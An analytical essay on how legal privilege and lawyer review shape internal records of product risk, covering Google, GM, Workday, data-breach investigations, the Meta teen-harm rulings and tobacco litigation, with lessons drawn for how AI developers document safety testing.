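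The department's main exhibits were three slides. One, from a 2015 orientation for new employees, explained how to make an email about a sensitive issue privileged. The others, from 2016 and 2019, were for employees who negotiated deals with phone makers and other partners. Both slides said that "any written communication" about two kinds of contract should include a lawyer, a privilege label and a request for guidance. The 2019 slide was dated six days after the department's first formal demand for documents.

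The emails are more revealing than the slides. One product-management director asked for someone to add a lawyer to a thread and "make it ACP [attorney-client privileged] by asking for advice." When another employee wanted to stop an email discussion, a colleague suggested copying in a lawyer instead. A vice president said he was including a lawyer because his message would contain "trigger words," which the Justice Department took to mean terms that Google taught employees to avoid, such as "leverage." In many of these threads, the lawyer never replied.

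Google (2022) answered that the department had misread three slides out of more than 4.5 million documents. It said the orientation slide came from a section on privacy, where employees often need legal advice, and that lawyers had to approve the contracts with phone makers. Other training told employees that a privilege label "does not make it so" and that "you can't fake" privilege. Google advised employees to avoid exaggeration and legal conclusions, and to consider how an email would look in *The New York Times*. The company added that it had already handed over more than 100,000 emails in which a lawyer had not replied.

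Google's slides show that it explained privilege correctly at least some of the time. Google also argued that some employees misunderstood the rules, which is plausible for people who put "privileged" on anything confidential. It is less plausible for the director, who wrote in an email about requesting advice as a way to obtain the label. But a few such emails do not prove that Google designed its training to produce them.

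Judge Amit Mehta ordered Google to re-review the emails it had withheld in which the lawyer had never responded, according to the law firm Proskauer's blog post *The Sound of “Silent Attorneys”* (2022). In August 2024 he ruled that Google had illegally maintained its search monopoly, but he declined to sanction the company for its handling of evidence. He also wrote that Google had trained its employees, "rather effectively," not to create "bad" evidence.

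By the Justice Department's count, its challenges led Google to drop privilege claims on tens of thousands of documents. Copying in lawyers therefore delayed many disclosures without preventing them. But the department had the resources for a long dispute over privilege. The injured chatbot user might have one lawyer, who would have to decide from one line in a privilege log whether to challenge the privilege claim on the manager's email.

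### When guidance makes a record more accurate

Employees do exaggerate, and exaggeration can mislead colleagues as well as juries. GM's slides describe a review of ten weeks of safety comments from employees who drove company cars. Reviewers judged that 34% contained inappropriate language, such as opinions, and that the other 66% could help someone solve a problem. One driver had written "Unbelievable Engineering screw up." Another gave details that could help a mechanic start diagnosing the fault, writing that the windshield wipers ran for 3 to 4 seconds and then stopped for 7 to 8 minutes.

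AI developers also need precise language. If testers call every odd answer "catastrophic," managers cannot tell which reports to read first. GM's list also includes "always" and "never," which a tester who has run 500 conversations should rarely use.

But the comments labeled unhelpful on the same GM slide include a driver's belief that the wheels were "too soft and weak" and could cause a serious problem. The driver may have been wrong, but an engineer could have checked. Under good guidance, the report would have kept the belief and given the reason for it.

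The colleague could follow that advice when reporting the chatbot finding without losing anything important. He could report the 31 missing warnings, say that they all came after the hundredth message, and add that he had tested only one pair of medicines. He could then write that a user might die and recommend delaying the release. This version would be more careful than his first draft but just as damaging in court.

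### What AI developers tell their employees

As of December 2026, no AI developer's rules on how its safety staff should write about risk appear to be public. Google develops AI, but the disputed slides concerned privacy and contracts with phone makers, so they do not show what the company tells people who test its models.

The lack of a public document is weak evidence that such rules do not exist. GM marked its writing guidelines confidential, and they became public six years later only because a regulator was investigating a fatal defect.

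If an AI developer did have a list of words to avoid, the most important entries might be the terms in its own safety framework, the published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and how it will respond. For example, if the developer had promised to delay a release when tests find a "dangerous capability," testers who had learned to write "elevated performance" instead could report the result accurately, and readers might not realize that the promise applied.

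## Safety tests and incident investigations run by lawyers

A company can put lawyers in charge of looking for a danger rather than edit what employees write about it. The company can then describe the test results and the report as part of a request for legal advice. If a court accepts that description, the company can withhold the whole report, however blunt it is.

### Setting up a privileged red team

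*Applying legal privilege protection for red teaming, assessing generative AI systems* explains how to bring red teaming under legal privilege. Eichen, Leong and Chuks-Okeke, lawyers at Luminos.Law, a firm that advises on AI, published the article on the website of the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. They start from the point that good red teaming produces extensive records, which could help a plaintiff.

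If the developer of the chatbot in the earlier example wanted to test its next model this way, its outside law firm would hire the testers and direct their work. Eichen and colleagues think the privilege claim is clearest if outside lawyers do the testing themselves. Lawyers may be able to do this for copyright, where they can compare an output with a protected text, but few law firms could judge advice about combining medicines. When the testers aren't lawyers, the claim depends on the *Kovel* idea that an expert can act as a lawyer's interpreter. Eichen and colleagues also suggest hiring a different vendor from the one that does the developer's ordinary testing.

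The engagement letter (the contract with the testers) states that the work will help the lawyers advise on legal liability. Later documents have to be consistent with that purpose, so the lawyers record how they relied on the findings, and the report connects each finding to a legal consequence. For example, a report for the chatbot's developer might give the number of missing warnings and then discuss negligence and consumer-protection law.

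Meanwhile, the product team runs its own tests of how well the model works. Eichen and colleagues call this a two-track approach and want different people on each track. The lawyers give the results from the legal track only to employees who need them to deal with the legal risks, keep a list of those employees, and tell them not to pass the results on.

The final precaution is to limit what the company discloses to outsiders. Releasing part of a report can waive privilege for the rest, especially if the company releases only the favorable findings. The paper concludes that the safest course is to give regulators and the public nothing based on the red teaming, or to keep any disclosure minimal and high-level.

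This is sound advice for protecting privilege, but it conflicts with the purpose of a public safety report. Eichen and colleagues wrote while President Biden's executive order on AI was in force, and they mention that it required some developers to report red-team results to the federal government. A developer could follow both the advice and the order by reporting the business tests and withholding the legal ones. Readers of its safety report would then see only the business results and couldn't tell whether the legal tests had found something worse.

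The authors wrote that no court had directly ruled on privilege for red teaming, and that their view was a best assessment based on older cases. They also warned that the other side can question employees about what the tests found, even employees who learned it only from the privileged report.

### The Workday ruling

A federal judge has since ruled on a similar test. Workday sells software that helps employers screen job applicants. Derek Mobley and other plaintiffs allege that its AI is more likely to reject people who are African American, disabled or over 40, and they asked for the company's internal data and audit documents. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2025), before the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the plaintiffs argued that any privilege covered communications about the data and not the underlying facts. Workday replied that its lawyers had curated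 the data, so the data was protected too.

Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler ruled for Workday on May 29, 2026. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that she relied on Workday's statements that its lawyers had curated the data, that the purpose was legal advice and not business, and that the company had not submitted the data to a regulator. The plaintiffs also pointed to a Workday "AI Fact Sheet" that mentioned the bias testing, but the judge held that mentioning the tests outside the lawsuit did not waive privilege. On this reasoning, a developer could tell customers that it tests for a danger and still withhold the results.

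Favro, in *AI Governance*, calls the decision striking because the judge did not treat the data as mere facts. The judge reasoned that the lawyers' selection of the data could reveal their thinking. Workday had also restricted the data, the test code and the results to people who needed them for legal advice.

The ruling supports much of what Eichen and colleagues recommend, but it does not bind other courts. Bias testing is also an easy case for privilege, because discrimination law forbids certain outcomes and a lawyer has an obvious use for tests that measure them. Eichen and colleagues expect privilege to be harder to establish when a company tests general performance with no particular law in mind. Much AI safety testing falls between the two. For example, a missing drug warning could lead to a lawsuit, but an engineer would want to know about it even if nobody could sue.

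### What courts accepted after data breaches

Courts have more experience with data breach investigations run by company lawyers. These cases are only an analogy for AI, but they involve the same privilege rules and a similar mix of engineering and legal work. Schwarcz and colleagues found that judges look at who hired and supervised the investigators, what the contract required, who paid, what the report contained, and who read it. These facts help a judge decide whether the company would have wanted a similar report without a lawsuit.

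The two-track method comes from the retailer Target, which suffered a data breach in 2013. Payment-card companies required an independent investigation, and Target accepted that plaintiffs could see the results. Target's lawyers commissioned a second investigation to help them advise the company. In 2015 a federal court in Minnesota held that the second investigation was privileged.

After the theft of data belonging to 100 million customers in 2019, Capital One and its outside law firm, Debevoise & Plimpton, hired the cybersecurity firm Mandiant to run a single investigation at the lawyers' direction. Mandiant sent its report to the lawyers first, and Capital One tried to keep the report confidential. But in 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered the bank to hand it over, because Capital One had not shown that the report would have looked different without the prospect of litigation. Mandiant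 had worked for the bank since 2015, and the new contract described virtually identical services. The report also went to the bank's board and dozens of technical employees.

In 2021 the law firm Clark Hill lost a similar argument in Washington, D.C., over an investigation of its own breach. The judge found that the firm had "papered the arrangement" with lawyers when it really wanted cybersecurity expertise. The investigation's report recommended security improvements, and Clark Hill had shared it with its IT staff and the FBI.

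Rutter's, a convenience-store chain, lost its privilege claim in Pennsylvania the same year, partly because of the wording of its contract with the investigators. The contract suggested that the company's lawyer did not yet know whether a breach had occurred, so the court doubted that the company was expecting a lawsuit over one. The investigators had also worked alongside the IT staff and sent their report directly to the company. A court could similarly doubt that an AI developer was expecting a lawsuit when it hired testers to find out whether a model had a dangerous fault.

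The health insurer Premera Blue Cross wanted to withhold technology audits from 2013 and 2014, before its 2015 data breach. A federal court in Oregon called the audits "normal business functions performed on a regular basis" and held that putting lawyers in charge of them did not make them privileged. The court would have protected a separate document if a lawyer had used the audits to write it in preparation for litigation.

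Other companies have succeeded in protecting their investigators' work. Experian, the credit bureau, protected a Mandiant report even though Mandiant had worked for it before. Its internal response team received only a redacted version. In a case about the hotel company Marriott, a judge protected work by IBM that included security recommendations, because the lawyers had brought IBM in for a "precise, limited problem" connected with regulators and litigation. The most reliable approach therefore seems to be to hire an investigator to help answer a narrow legal question and to share the report with few people outside the legal team.

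Breach lawyers are less enthusiastic about the two-track method than Eichen and colleagues are. None of the lawyers Schwarcz and colleagues interviewed recommended it as a way to strengthen privilege, and they thought it too costly and unnecessary for that purpose. One argued that other lawyers had misread the Target case, where the card companies would have required the first investigation anyway. AI developers may be closer to Target's position than most breached companies are, since developers usually have to test a model before release regardless of what their lawyers want.

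### Routine evaluations before a launch

Of these examples, Premera's audits most resemble a developer's standard tests before a launch. A developer runs those tests on every major model to find faults and decide whether to release it. If the developer has published a safety framework that promises the tests, a plaintiff can use the promise as evidence that they would have taken place without lawyers. In the chatbot example, the 500 test conversations would look like ordinary business testing even if a lawyer had signed the testers' contract.

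Schwarcz and colleagues argue that technical work does not become legal advice just because a law requires it, even when a lawyer coordinates it. But in the KBR case, the D.C. Circuit protected an investigation that regulations required, asking only whether legal advice was one of its significant purposes. A developer might do better in a court that applies that standard. Privilege is also more likely to cover a safety test with a narrower scope. In a case involving the restaurant chain Arby's, a court protected communications with a consultant whom the company's lawyers had hired before its data breach, solely to help them judge whether the company met the card industry's security standard.

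Workday's success is harder to reconcile with Premera's loss, because Favro reports that Workday appears to test its products for bias regularly. Workday probably won because the judge accepted that it used its results for legal advice and not to run the business. Few developers could say that about a test they use to decide whether a model is ready for release.

Work-product protection is also difficult to claim at this stage. Schwarcz and colleagues note that a company can rarely expect a lawsuit over a security failure that has not happened. A developer already facing lawsuits over an earlier model's medical advice would have a stronger argument for protecting its tests of the next model for the same fault.

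The developer could strengthen its privilege claim by keeping the lawyers' test results out of the launch meeting, but the managers at that meeting need them most. A lawyer could tell the managers to delay the model without telling them the failure rate, but they would then have to weigh a five-week delay against a risk of unknown size.

### Interviews with breach lawyers and investigators

The best evidence of what happens when lawyers run technical investigations is the study by Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, which covers cybersecurity, mostly the period after a breach. The researchers carried out 69 interviews of 30 to 60 minutes each between 2020 and 2022. *Lessons Lost* (Woods, Böhme and colleagues, 2023), a companion paper on the same interviews, lists 28 lawyers, 20 incident responders, 16 people from the insurance industry and five others, including regulators. The figures on lawyers'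 practices come from 23 lawyers in the second stage of the research.

To find interviewees, the researchers began with the lists of approved law firms and investigators that cyber insurers give their customers. They also emailed the heads of cybersecurity practices at large law firms, advertised, and asked participants to suggest others. They reached 70% of the law firms and 65% of the investigation firms that worked with more than two insurers. They did not interview companies' general counsel.

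The researchers first identified specific tactics in the lawyers' answers, such as discouraging formal reports. They then went back through the notes and recorded whether each lawyer had supported, contradicted or qualified each tactic. They coded 24 questions and left an answer blank if they were unsure what the lawyer believed. They also sent participants a summary of the findings, which led to minor changes.

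The sample covers the firms that insurers use most. But people who agreed to talk may differ from those who did not, and the researchers did not track how many declined. They relied largely on written notes, so some quotations may not be exact. Schwarcz and colleagues acknowledge that interviews cannot establish how common a practice is across the industry or what causes it.

### Fewer reports, especially after bad failures

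None of the 23 lawyers always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half routinely told them not to. Lawyers who depended on insurers for their work were the most likely to do this. One lawyer estimated that about 75% of cases produced a written report before the Capital One decision and fewer than 25% did afterward. One investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in under 5% of cases, "because in such a report we would have to document all the ..."

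Whether lawyers asked for a written report often depended on what the investigators had found. A company that suffered a breach despite strong security was more likely to get one. Several lawyers said they would probably not ask for a report if the company's security was very poor, if it had responded negligently, or if a lawsuit was likely. One said that findings can be "just so bad that you don't want to reduce that to writing." The surviving reports would therefore overrepresent companies with strong security.

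When investigators did write a report, nearly all the lawyers helped shape it. One asked investigators not to use adjectives or adverbs. A former investigator described two or three days of argument with lawyers who did not want the report to call a particular server vulnerable.

Lawyers were especially wary of written recommendations. One gave the example of investigators who propose nine improvements to a client that makes only three. If one of the other six would have stopped the next attack, the list becomes evidence of negligence. Recommendations can also make a report look like business advice rather than legal advice, as they did for Clark Hill. Many lawyers therefore had the investigators explain their recommendations by phone or on a few slides, or summarized them in a memo themselves.

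Investigators thought that giving advice orally, without a written report, made repairs harder. One said that a client might need to block or allow 7,000 internet addresses, which nobody can do from a phone call. Employees who hear the advice may leave the company before carrying it out. An IT director who wants money for better security can show managers a report from outside experts, but not a conversation that only the lawyers heard. Investigators also complained that lawyers made mistakes or left things out when passing on recommendations.

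Lawyers' involvement did some of its damage during the investigation itself. Lawyers often preferred new investigators because a court might see an existing contractor's work as ordinary business, but the new investigators had to learn the client's network while an attack was still under way. Some lawyers required investigators to send requests for information through them, and one investigator warned that short-lived digital evidence could disappear in the meantime. The employees who knew the systems best sometimes joined a call to answer a question and then had to leave before the wider discussion.

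The evidence of harm here comes from investigators' accounts rather than measurements. Woods and colleagues doubted that participants could isolate the effect of legal tactics on security, partly because people don't like to blame their own profession. They suggested measuring outcomes such as how long companies take to contain an attack. Until someone does, there will be much better evidence about what lawyers tell investigators to write than about whether the lawyers' advice leads to more breaches.

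### What insurers and regulators learned

Insurers almost never received written findings, although they often paid for the investigation. Lawyers usually answered insurers' factual questions by phone. One insurance broker described lawyers who presented slides but refused to share copies or allow photographs. An underwriter whose company lost heavily to ransomware in 2020 said it had rebuilt its pricing model from the underwriter's own understanding rather than real data. Insurers mostly accepted the lack of written findings, because they would also have to pay if the documents helped a plaintiff win.

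Regulators' access to information about breaches depended on how much power they had over the company. A state insurance regulator could usually get this information from insurers because it could threaten their licenses. One lawyer always complied with Securities and Exchange Commission requests, to protect the client's relationship with the agency, but many lawyers saw little benefit in cooperating with the Federal Trade Commission. Another regulator had almost stopped asking for reports because usually nobody had written one. It could usually establish without a report whether a company had broken the law, but a decision about one company does not necessarily give others the technical details they need to avoid the same failure.

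### The lawyers' replies

Many lawyers thought clients got enough guidance from a conversation or a legal memo. According to Woods and colleagues, most did not believe that companies were less likely to follow spoken recommendations than written ones, though a sizable minority disagreed. One of those who disagreed estimated that a spoken report covers about half of what a client needs. Another wanted written recommendations because a judge might see their absence as an attempt to hide information from plaintiffs.

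The lawyers also defended their control over early messages by pointing out that investigators often guess wrong in them. In one case, a chief executive learned that someone had compromised the IT director's computer and concluded that the attack had started there. Timestamps later showed that it had begun earlier. A plaintiff could quote the first theory long after the investigators had abandoned it. This risk is a good reason to label guesses as guesses and record corrections, but a weaker reason to omit the final report, where the corrections belong.

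Some written recommendations are also poor. Lawyers complained that investigators copied standard lists from one client to the next, partly to sell more services, and that the lists sometimes included steps the client had already taken. They also defended the use of new investigators, noting that a firm hired to prevent a breach has a reason to play down its own mistakes. Using new investigators would therefore be sensible even without privilege.

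Legal caution seems excessive in many cases. Schwarcz and colleagues cite research showing that most cyber incidents never lead to a lawsuit and that few of the resulting lawsuits reach discovery. They suggest that some specialist firms may emphasize privilege because it keeps lawyers in charge of the work. But a lawyer advising one client has to consider the small chance of a very expensive case, while much of the benefit of a good written record goes to other companies.

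### Why an uncertain rule can do more damage

Schwarcz and colleagues contrast these investigations with the security tests that companies run before a breach. Courts rarely protect those tests, and lawyers know it. Most interviewees thought that companies run them anyway because better security is worth the legal risk. Lawyers did tone down alarming language in some of the paperwork, and one told a testing firm to leave a terrible report in draft. But the researchers found only limited evidence that worries about legal risk seriously weakened the tests.

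The earlier model of a written warning helps explain the difference. In that model, the warning added $9 million to the expected cost of a fault the company did not intend to fix. Suppose privilege, if it held, would keep the warning out of court, and the plaintiff could not prove the same facts through witnesses. The warning would then add nothing to the expected cost if privilege were certain to hold, $9 million if it were certain to fail, and $4.5 million if the chances were even.

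On those figures, a clear refusal of privilege would discourage written records more than an uncertain rule does. But uncertainty also gives the company a reason to rearrange its investigation. If hiring investigators it didn't know, leaving out recommendations and excluding engineers raised the chance of privilege from 50% to 80%, the company would save $2.7 million in expected costs. If the rule clearly granted or clearly refused privilege, these steps would save nothing, and the company could let investigators talk to anyone who might help.

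However, privilege may not explain all of the difference between tests before and after a breach. Before a breach there are no victims to sue, so lawyers have less to fear from a document whatever the rule on privilege. When the Capital One decision made disclosure more likely, lawyers reported commissioning fewer written reports. A clear rule against privilege might therefore bring engineers back into the discussion but leave even less in writing. A clear rule in favor of privilege would make it safer to write things down but harder for injured people to find out what happened, so Schwarcz and colleagues would combine new protection for breach investigations with compulsory disclosure of the technical evidence.

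### What carries over to AI incidents

If a chatbot leaves out a drug warning and a user falls ill and threatens to sue, the developer's lawyers will face the same privilege rules as a hacked company's lawyers. They will have the same reasons to ask for findings by phone and to keep recommendations out of any report. The temptation may be stronger for the developer, because a hacked company can blame a criminal for part of the harm, while an investigation of the chatbot is likely to describe a fault in the developer's own product.

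Other parts of the study apply less well to AI developers. Cyber insurers send many customers to a law firm through an emergency hotline, and the law firms that depend on this work were the most opposed to written reports. Large AI developers are more likely to hire big law firms, whose lawyers more often made exceptions to this opposition. The developers also publish safety reports and may want to show regulators how they fixed a fault, so they have a reason to want findings they can share.

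Evidence about an AI fault may also last longer than traces of an intruder, which can disappear within hours. A developer that keeps the old model and the conversation logs can repeat the test months later.

The biggest practical difference may be who can make the repair. Outside specialists can often tell a hacked company which server to fix. But when a chatbot fails to give a warning, the cause may lie in the training data, the developer's instructions to the model, or how the system handles long conversations, and several internal teams may have to work on it together. If the lawyers tell only a few executives what the investigators found, those teams may have to repeat much of the investigation before they can fix the chatbot.

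## Lawyers' edits to internal research: the Meta rulings

At Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, company lawyers reviewed employees' research and asked for changes. Lawyers who run breach investigations, by contrast, mostly influence what outside specialists write. The Meta research concerned social media and virtual reality, not AI models, so it is another analogy for AI safety work. But Meta also develops AI, and this is the clearest example of the practice that courts have examined at an AI developer. Three courts have ruled on the same four documents, and a jury has seen the text of one employee chat.

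### The District of Columbia order

The District of Columbia sued Meta in October 2023 under its consumer-protection law, over harm to teenagers' mental health. During discovery, Meta handed over four documents in which its researchers discussed what lawyers had told them. When the District pointed them out in 2025, Meta clawed them back, claiming they were privileged. Judge Yvonne Williams read them privately and ruled on October 23, 2025 that Meta had to produce them.

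The documents date from November 12, 2022 to July 7, 2023, according to the Superior Court of the District of Columbia's *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege*. In the first two, researchers passed on lawyers' advice to remove parts of a study showing that Meta knew teenagers were developmentally vulnerable, because government investigators could use that material. The third described lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on harm to teenagers' mental health. The fourth concerned a presentation for executives about harmful content that teenagers see. Judge Williams quoted the words "remove," "block," "button[] up," "limit" and "update" from the advice. These words came from researchers' accounts of what the lawyers wanted, but Meta did not dispute that the accounts were accurate.

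Williams rejected two of the District's arguments. The District complained that Meta's privilege log was inadequate, but she had read the documents, and both sides agreed that they generally contained privileged communications. The District also argued that Meta had waived privilege, because a senior executive had denied in a 2021 interview that Meta buries research it dislikes, and because researchers had given testimony that, in the District's view, contradicted their messages. Williams found no waiver because neither the executive nor the researchers had revealed any specific legal advice.

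The crime-fraud argument succeeded, largely because of timing. Federal lawsuits over teenagers' mental health were under way in California by October 6, 2022, five weeks before the earliest document. Williams found probable cause to believe that Meta had sought and followed legal advice to "obfuscate its potential liability" in those lawsuits. She treated this as misconduct serious enough to remove the privilege.

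Williams wrote in a footnote that she had found only probable cause, and that whether Meta had in fact acted on such advice was not before her. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Loses Bid to Block Internal Docs on Teen Mental Health* (2025) made the same point. A Meta spokesperson called the messages routine and appropriate discussions between lawyers and their client, according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*.

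Meta asked Williams to reconsider. She refused in January 2026 and wrote that the company could not use "sleight of hand" to recharacterize the messages, as Curley reported in *Meta Can't Revisit Order Blocking Clawback Of Attorney Docs* (2026). She also gave a new reason, that the messages were "direct evidence that Meta engaged in a consumer fraud." The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice, two business groups that support Meta on this issue, quote that passage in their *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026).

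### The same documents in California

On January 12, 2026, a week after Williams's second ruling, Magistrate Judge Peter Kang of the federal court in Northern California reached the opposite conclusion about the same four documents. *An Attorney-Client Communication Advising Spoliation is Not Privileged* (Berman, 2026) quotes his order at length but dates it to June. Kang agreed that privilege may not protect a lawyer's advice to destroy or irreversibly alter evidence, but he found that nobody had done either.

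| Document | Williams's description | Kang's findings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Advice to remove passages on teenagers' vulnerability | Employees discussed changing a study proposal but ultimately kept the language |
| 3 | Efforts to block or redesign research on teenagers' mental health | Employees discussed redesigning the study with lawyers, but the disputed messages did not mention altering evidence |
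| 4 | Advice on a presentation about harmful content | Lawyers suggested several edits, and the slides changed |

In each case Meta said it still had the versions from before the lawyers' advice, but it had not produced all of them. Kang ordered it to produce them because the plaintiffs could then compare the drafts to see what had changed. Yuan (2026), in *Meta didn't engage in evidence destruction in social media case*, describes producing them as a condition of keeping the messages confidential. If the earlier versions turned out not to exist, the plaintiffs could ask again.

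Three days later, a state judge in Los Angeles also upheld the privilege. The ruling, as quoted in the business groups' brief, protects lawyers' advice on the direction of future research, how to characterize it and whether to publish it, as long as nobody destroys evidence of the research or conceals it in litigation.

Comparing drafts recovers deleted words, but not data that nobody collected. If a lawyer cuts "31 of 500 conversations" from the chatbot developer's test report, an earlier draft will still contain the figure. But if the lawyer persuades the team to stop every test conversation at 50 messages, no draft will mention the missing warnings, because the chatbot left them out only after the hundredth message. Kang's reasoning is therefore more reassuring about the edited slides than about the redesigned study. Redesigning a study is not necessarily misconduct, however, because a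 company has no general duty to do research that would help its opponents.

### Why the judges disagreed

Kang had more evidence than Williams did, because he considered sworn statements in which the employees denied that lawyers had told them to delete, conceal or alter research data. Williams relied on the messages and declined to take such statements into account when Meta asked her to reconsider her ruling.

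They also applied different law. Kang followed the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, and noted that its crime-fraud standard is not identical to the District's. The business groups point out that the Ninth Circuit has required proof that the exception is more likely than not to apply, a harder standard to meet than probable cause.

The judges may have differed most in what they counted as misconduct. Kang asked whether anyone had destroyed evidence, and he could answer that from the surviving drafts. Williams asked whether lawyers had helped Meta obscure its liability. She could have reached the same conclusion even after seeing every draft, because the survival of an older copy doesn't change whether lawyers tried to make a document less revealing.

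Meta asked the D.C. Court of Appeals for a writ of mandamus, an exceptional order that would have overturned Williams's rulings before the case ended. The court refused in July 2026. According to MLex's *DC Court of Appeals denies Meta petition to keep documents confidential* (2026), it would have intervened only if the record "clearly and indisputably foreclosed" the conclusion that Meta had used legal advice to further a fraud. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) summarizes the decision as finding no "clear and indisputable error." The court therefore left Williams's rulings in force without deciding that they were correct.

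### The slide deck at trial

In May 2026, Kang again refused to apply the crime-fraud exception to messages about a slide deck but ordered Meta to produce the original slides, according to the Daily Journal's *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL* (2026). By August, 29 states were at trial against Meta in Oakland before Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who instead asked whether the lawyers had been giving legal advice at all. In her view, a lawyer who comments on ongoing research is giving business advice, which is not privileged, according to the Daily Journal's *Meta judge draws line between legal, business advice in privilege fight* (2026).

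During testimony on August 25, she overruled Kang and let the states see an entire employee chat from July 7, 2023. MLex (2026) published much of the text. The chat is almost certainly the fourth document in the District's case, because the date, the subject and the phrase "buttoned up" match.

Instagram employees prepared slides on teenagers' safety for Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, and Max Eulenstein, its head of product. A company lawyer began editing them, and at least five more joined in. The lawyers changed a statement that teenagers and parents were "worried" about social media to say that they "care deeply" about it. They also removed figures showing that teenagers saw harmful content more often than adults did, including eating-disorder content at 2.5 times the adult rate.

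One employee copied into the chat a lawyer's instruction to get the deck "buttoned up so there's no litigation exposure risk" for the two executives. The employee guessed that the lawyers did not want a "paper trail" showing that leaders who might have to testify had seen the data. Another employee thought the aim was to avoid "more facebook files," a reference to 2021 newspaper articles based on documents that the whistleblower Frances Haugen had leaked.

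Francesco Fogu, Instagram's director of product design, testified that nobody had told him to "hide data from leadership" before. But he said that he could still give the executives the figures aloud and that the slides linked to reports containing them, according to Engadget's *Adam Mosseri says it's 'news to me'*. He said the meeting led to Teen Accounts, a set of protections Instagram launched in 2024. Mosseri testified that he had known nothing about the instruction and had never encouraged employees to bring him less information. Michigan Public (2026) reported his view that it "makes sense" for the people preparing a document to check its accuracy.

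If Fogu's account is right, the edits did not stop the executives from learning about the danger or acting on it, but they made the slides a poorer record of what the executives knew. The chatbot developer could do the same by cutting the failure rate from its launch slides and having the tester mention it at the meeting. Managers might still make a good decision, but someone who later read only the slides would think they had never been told the failure rate.

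The states settled with Meta the next day for $17.1 billion, so the trial ended without a verdict. Gonzalez Rogers approved the deal but raised concerns about how Meta was handling privilege, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*. In September she ordered the company to reconsider its privilege claims on 300 documents in the remaining lawsuits. The plaintiffs had complained of a "culture of privilege abuse" and pointed to Instagram hats embroidered with "a/c priv," according to Law360's *Meta Flaunts 'Abuse' Of Atty-Client Privilege, Judge Told*.

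Privilege claims can delay plaintiffs even if the company later withdraws them. In March, school districts and attorneys general complained that Meta had removed 73,841 documents from its privilege logs and produced them months after the deadline for gathering facts, as Atkins reported in *Meta To Face Sanctions Bid Over Addiction MDL Privilege Log* (2026).

### One researcher's account of legal review

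Jason Sattizahn worked at Meta for more than six years, including on virtual reality. He and five other current and former researchers gave Congress thousands of pages of documents. In his 2025 written answers to senators, *Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn*, he said that lawyers reviewed research on "sensitive" subjects, such as harm to children, from the design of a study to the distribution of its findings.

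He wrote that before a study began, lawyers sometimes rejected it because it would be "risky" for Meta to have the data, or required changes so that researchers would collect less incriminating information. They ruled out analyses that might make a product look harmful. They told researchers how to frame their reports and which colleagues could read them. After Haugen's disclosures in 2021, lawyers edited the results in nearly every report he published inside the company.

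In one case, Sattizahn's research had found that virtual reality caused emotional and psychological harm, particularly to women. He wrote that a lawyer then told him to remove every survey question about emotion or psychological well-being. When he objected, the lawyer replied, "I know, this is ridiculous, but we have to do it." If his account is accurate, the next survey could not have shown whether the harm was getting worse. An AI developer could lose the same kind of evidence by dropping questions about emotional dependence from a survey of chatbot users.

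Meta has denied that its lawyers could approve or reject research projects, and it says they never edit results. Its spokespeople called the researchers' evidence "stitched together to fit a predetermined and false narrative" and said the company had approved almost 180 studies of safety and well-being in virtual reality since 2022. Sattizahn's account is consistent with that number, since he says that he and the other whistleblowers did many of those studies under the restrictions he describes. Meta's claim that lawyers never edit results is harder to reconcile with the July 2023 chat, in which lawyers removed statistics. But they were editing a presentation about Instagram, and the underlying reports still contained the data.

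The two sides also disagree about why Meta deleted data from an interview about sexual harm to a child. Meta said privacy law requires companies to delete information collected from children under 13 without a parent's verifiable consent. Sattizahn replied that the child's mother had consented, and that the researchers had not interviewed the child or collected identifying information.

Gonzalez Rogers refused to bar all of Sattizahn's testimony about company lawyers, but she questioned whether virtual reality research was relevant to a case about Facebook and Instagram. A Los Angeles judge had restricted his testimony in a similar case. His answers are detailed, but they come from a critic of the company, and no court has ruled on whether they are true.

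### The argument for keeping such advice privileged

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice argue that Williams's reasoning would remove privilege from ordinary legal advice. Lawyers routinely review drafts for language that an opponent might distort. They may ask an engineer to label a guess as a guess, or not to write "this is negligence" in a technical note. Such advice can make a lawsuit harder for plaintiffs to win, so under Williams's first ruling it might count as "obfuscating" liability. The groups consider her second reason equally broad, because plaintiffs often allege fraud and could then demand the company's legal advice as evidence.

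The groups are right that "obfuscate" is too vague to be a good test. It could cover the better advice in GM's training, such as reporting the length of a crack instead of writing "failed." Their complaint about procedure is also fair, since Williams applied the exception without hearing evidence on how Meta had used the advice.

But their examples of ordinary advice do not cover everything in the Meta documents. A statistic showing that teenagers see eating-disorder content 2.5 times as often as adults is neither a guess nor a legal conclusion, so removing it does not make the slides more accurate. Advice to drop a survey question also goes well beyond careful wording.

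The brief also predicts that companies may censor their own documents without consulting lawyers if they cannot rely on privilege. The fall in written breach reports after the Capital One decision makes this plausible. In the July 2023 chat, however, the lawyers themselves were removing the data, so privilege would have protected the instructions to censor.

The groups warn that the exception could become broad enough to defeat the rule, but courts have not readily applied it. In September 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California declined to apply the exception in its *Discovery Order* in *Kadrey v. Meta*, a copyright case about AI training.

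Gonzalez Rogers's approach avoids some of these problems because a judge does not have to find probable cause of misconduct. It also allows privilege for a lawyer's purely legal opinion, and she upheld Meta's claim over one such document. Her approach is debatable too, since the lawyers who edited the slides said they were worried about litigation, and Meta's trial lawyer strongly objected to the ruling. A court using the broader test from the KBR case might well have protected the same messages.

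Even if a lawyer's instruction to change a report stays privileged, Judge Gonzalez Rogers would let a researcher describe what the report contained before the change, because privilege does not cover facts.

### The tobacco precedent

Lawyers for the US tobacco industry intervened in research much more extensively. In *United States v. Philip Morris USA, Inc.* (2006), Judge Gladys Kessler ruled that cigarette companies had violated federal racketeering law by deceiving the public about the dangers of smoking. She found that the companies' lawyers had told scientists what to research and what to avoid, and had vetted papers to protect the industry. She also found that the lawyers had devised policies for destroying documents and made baseless claims of privilege.

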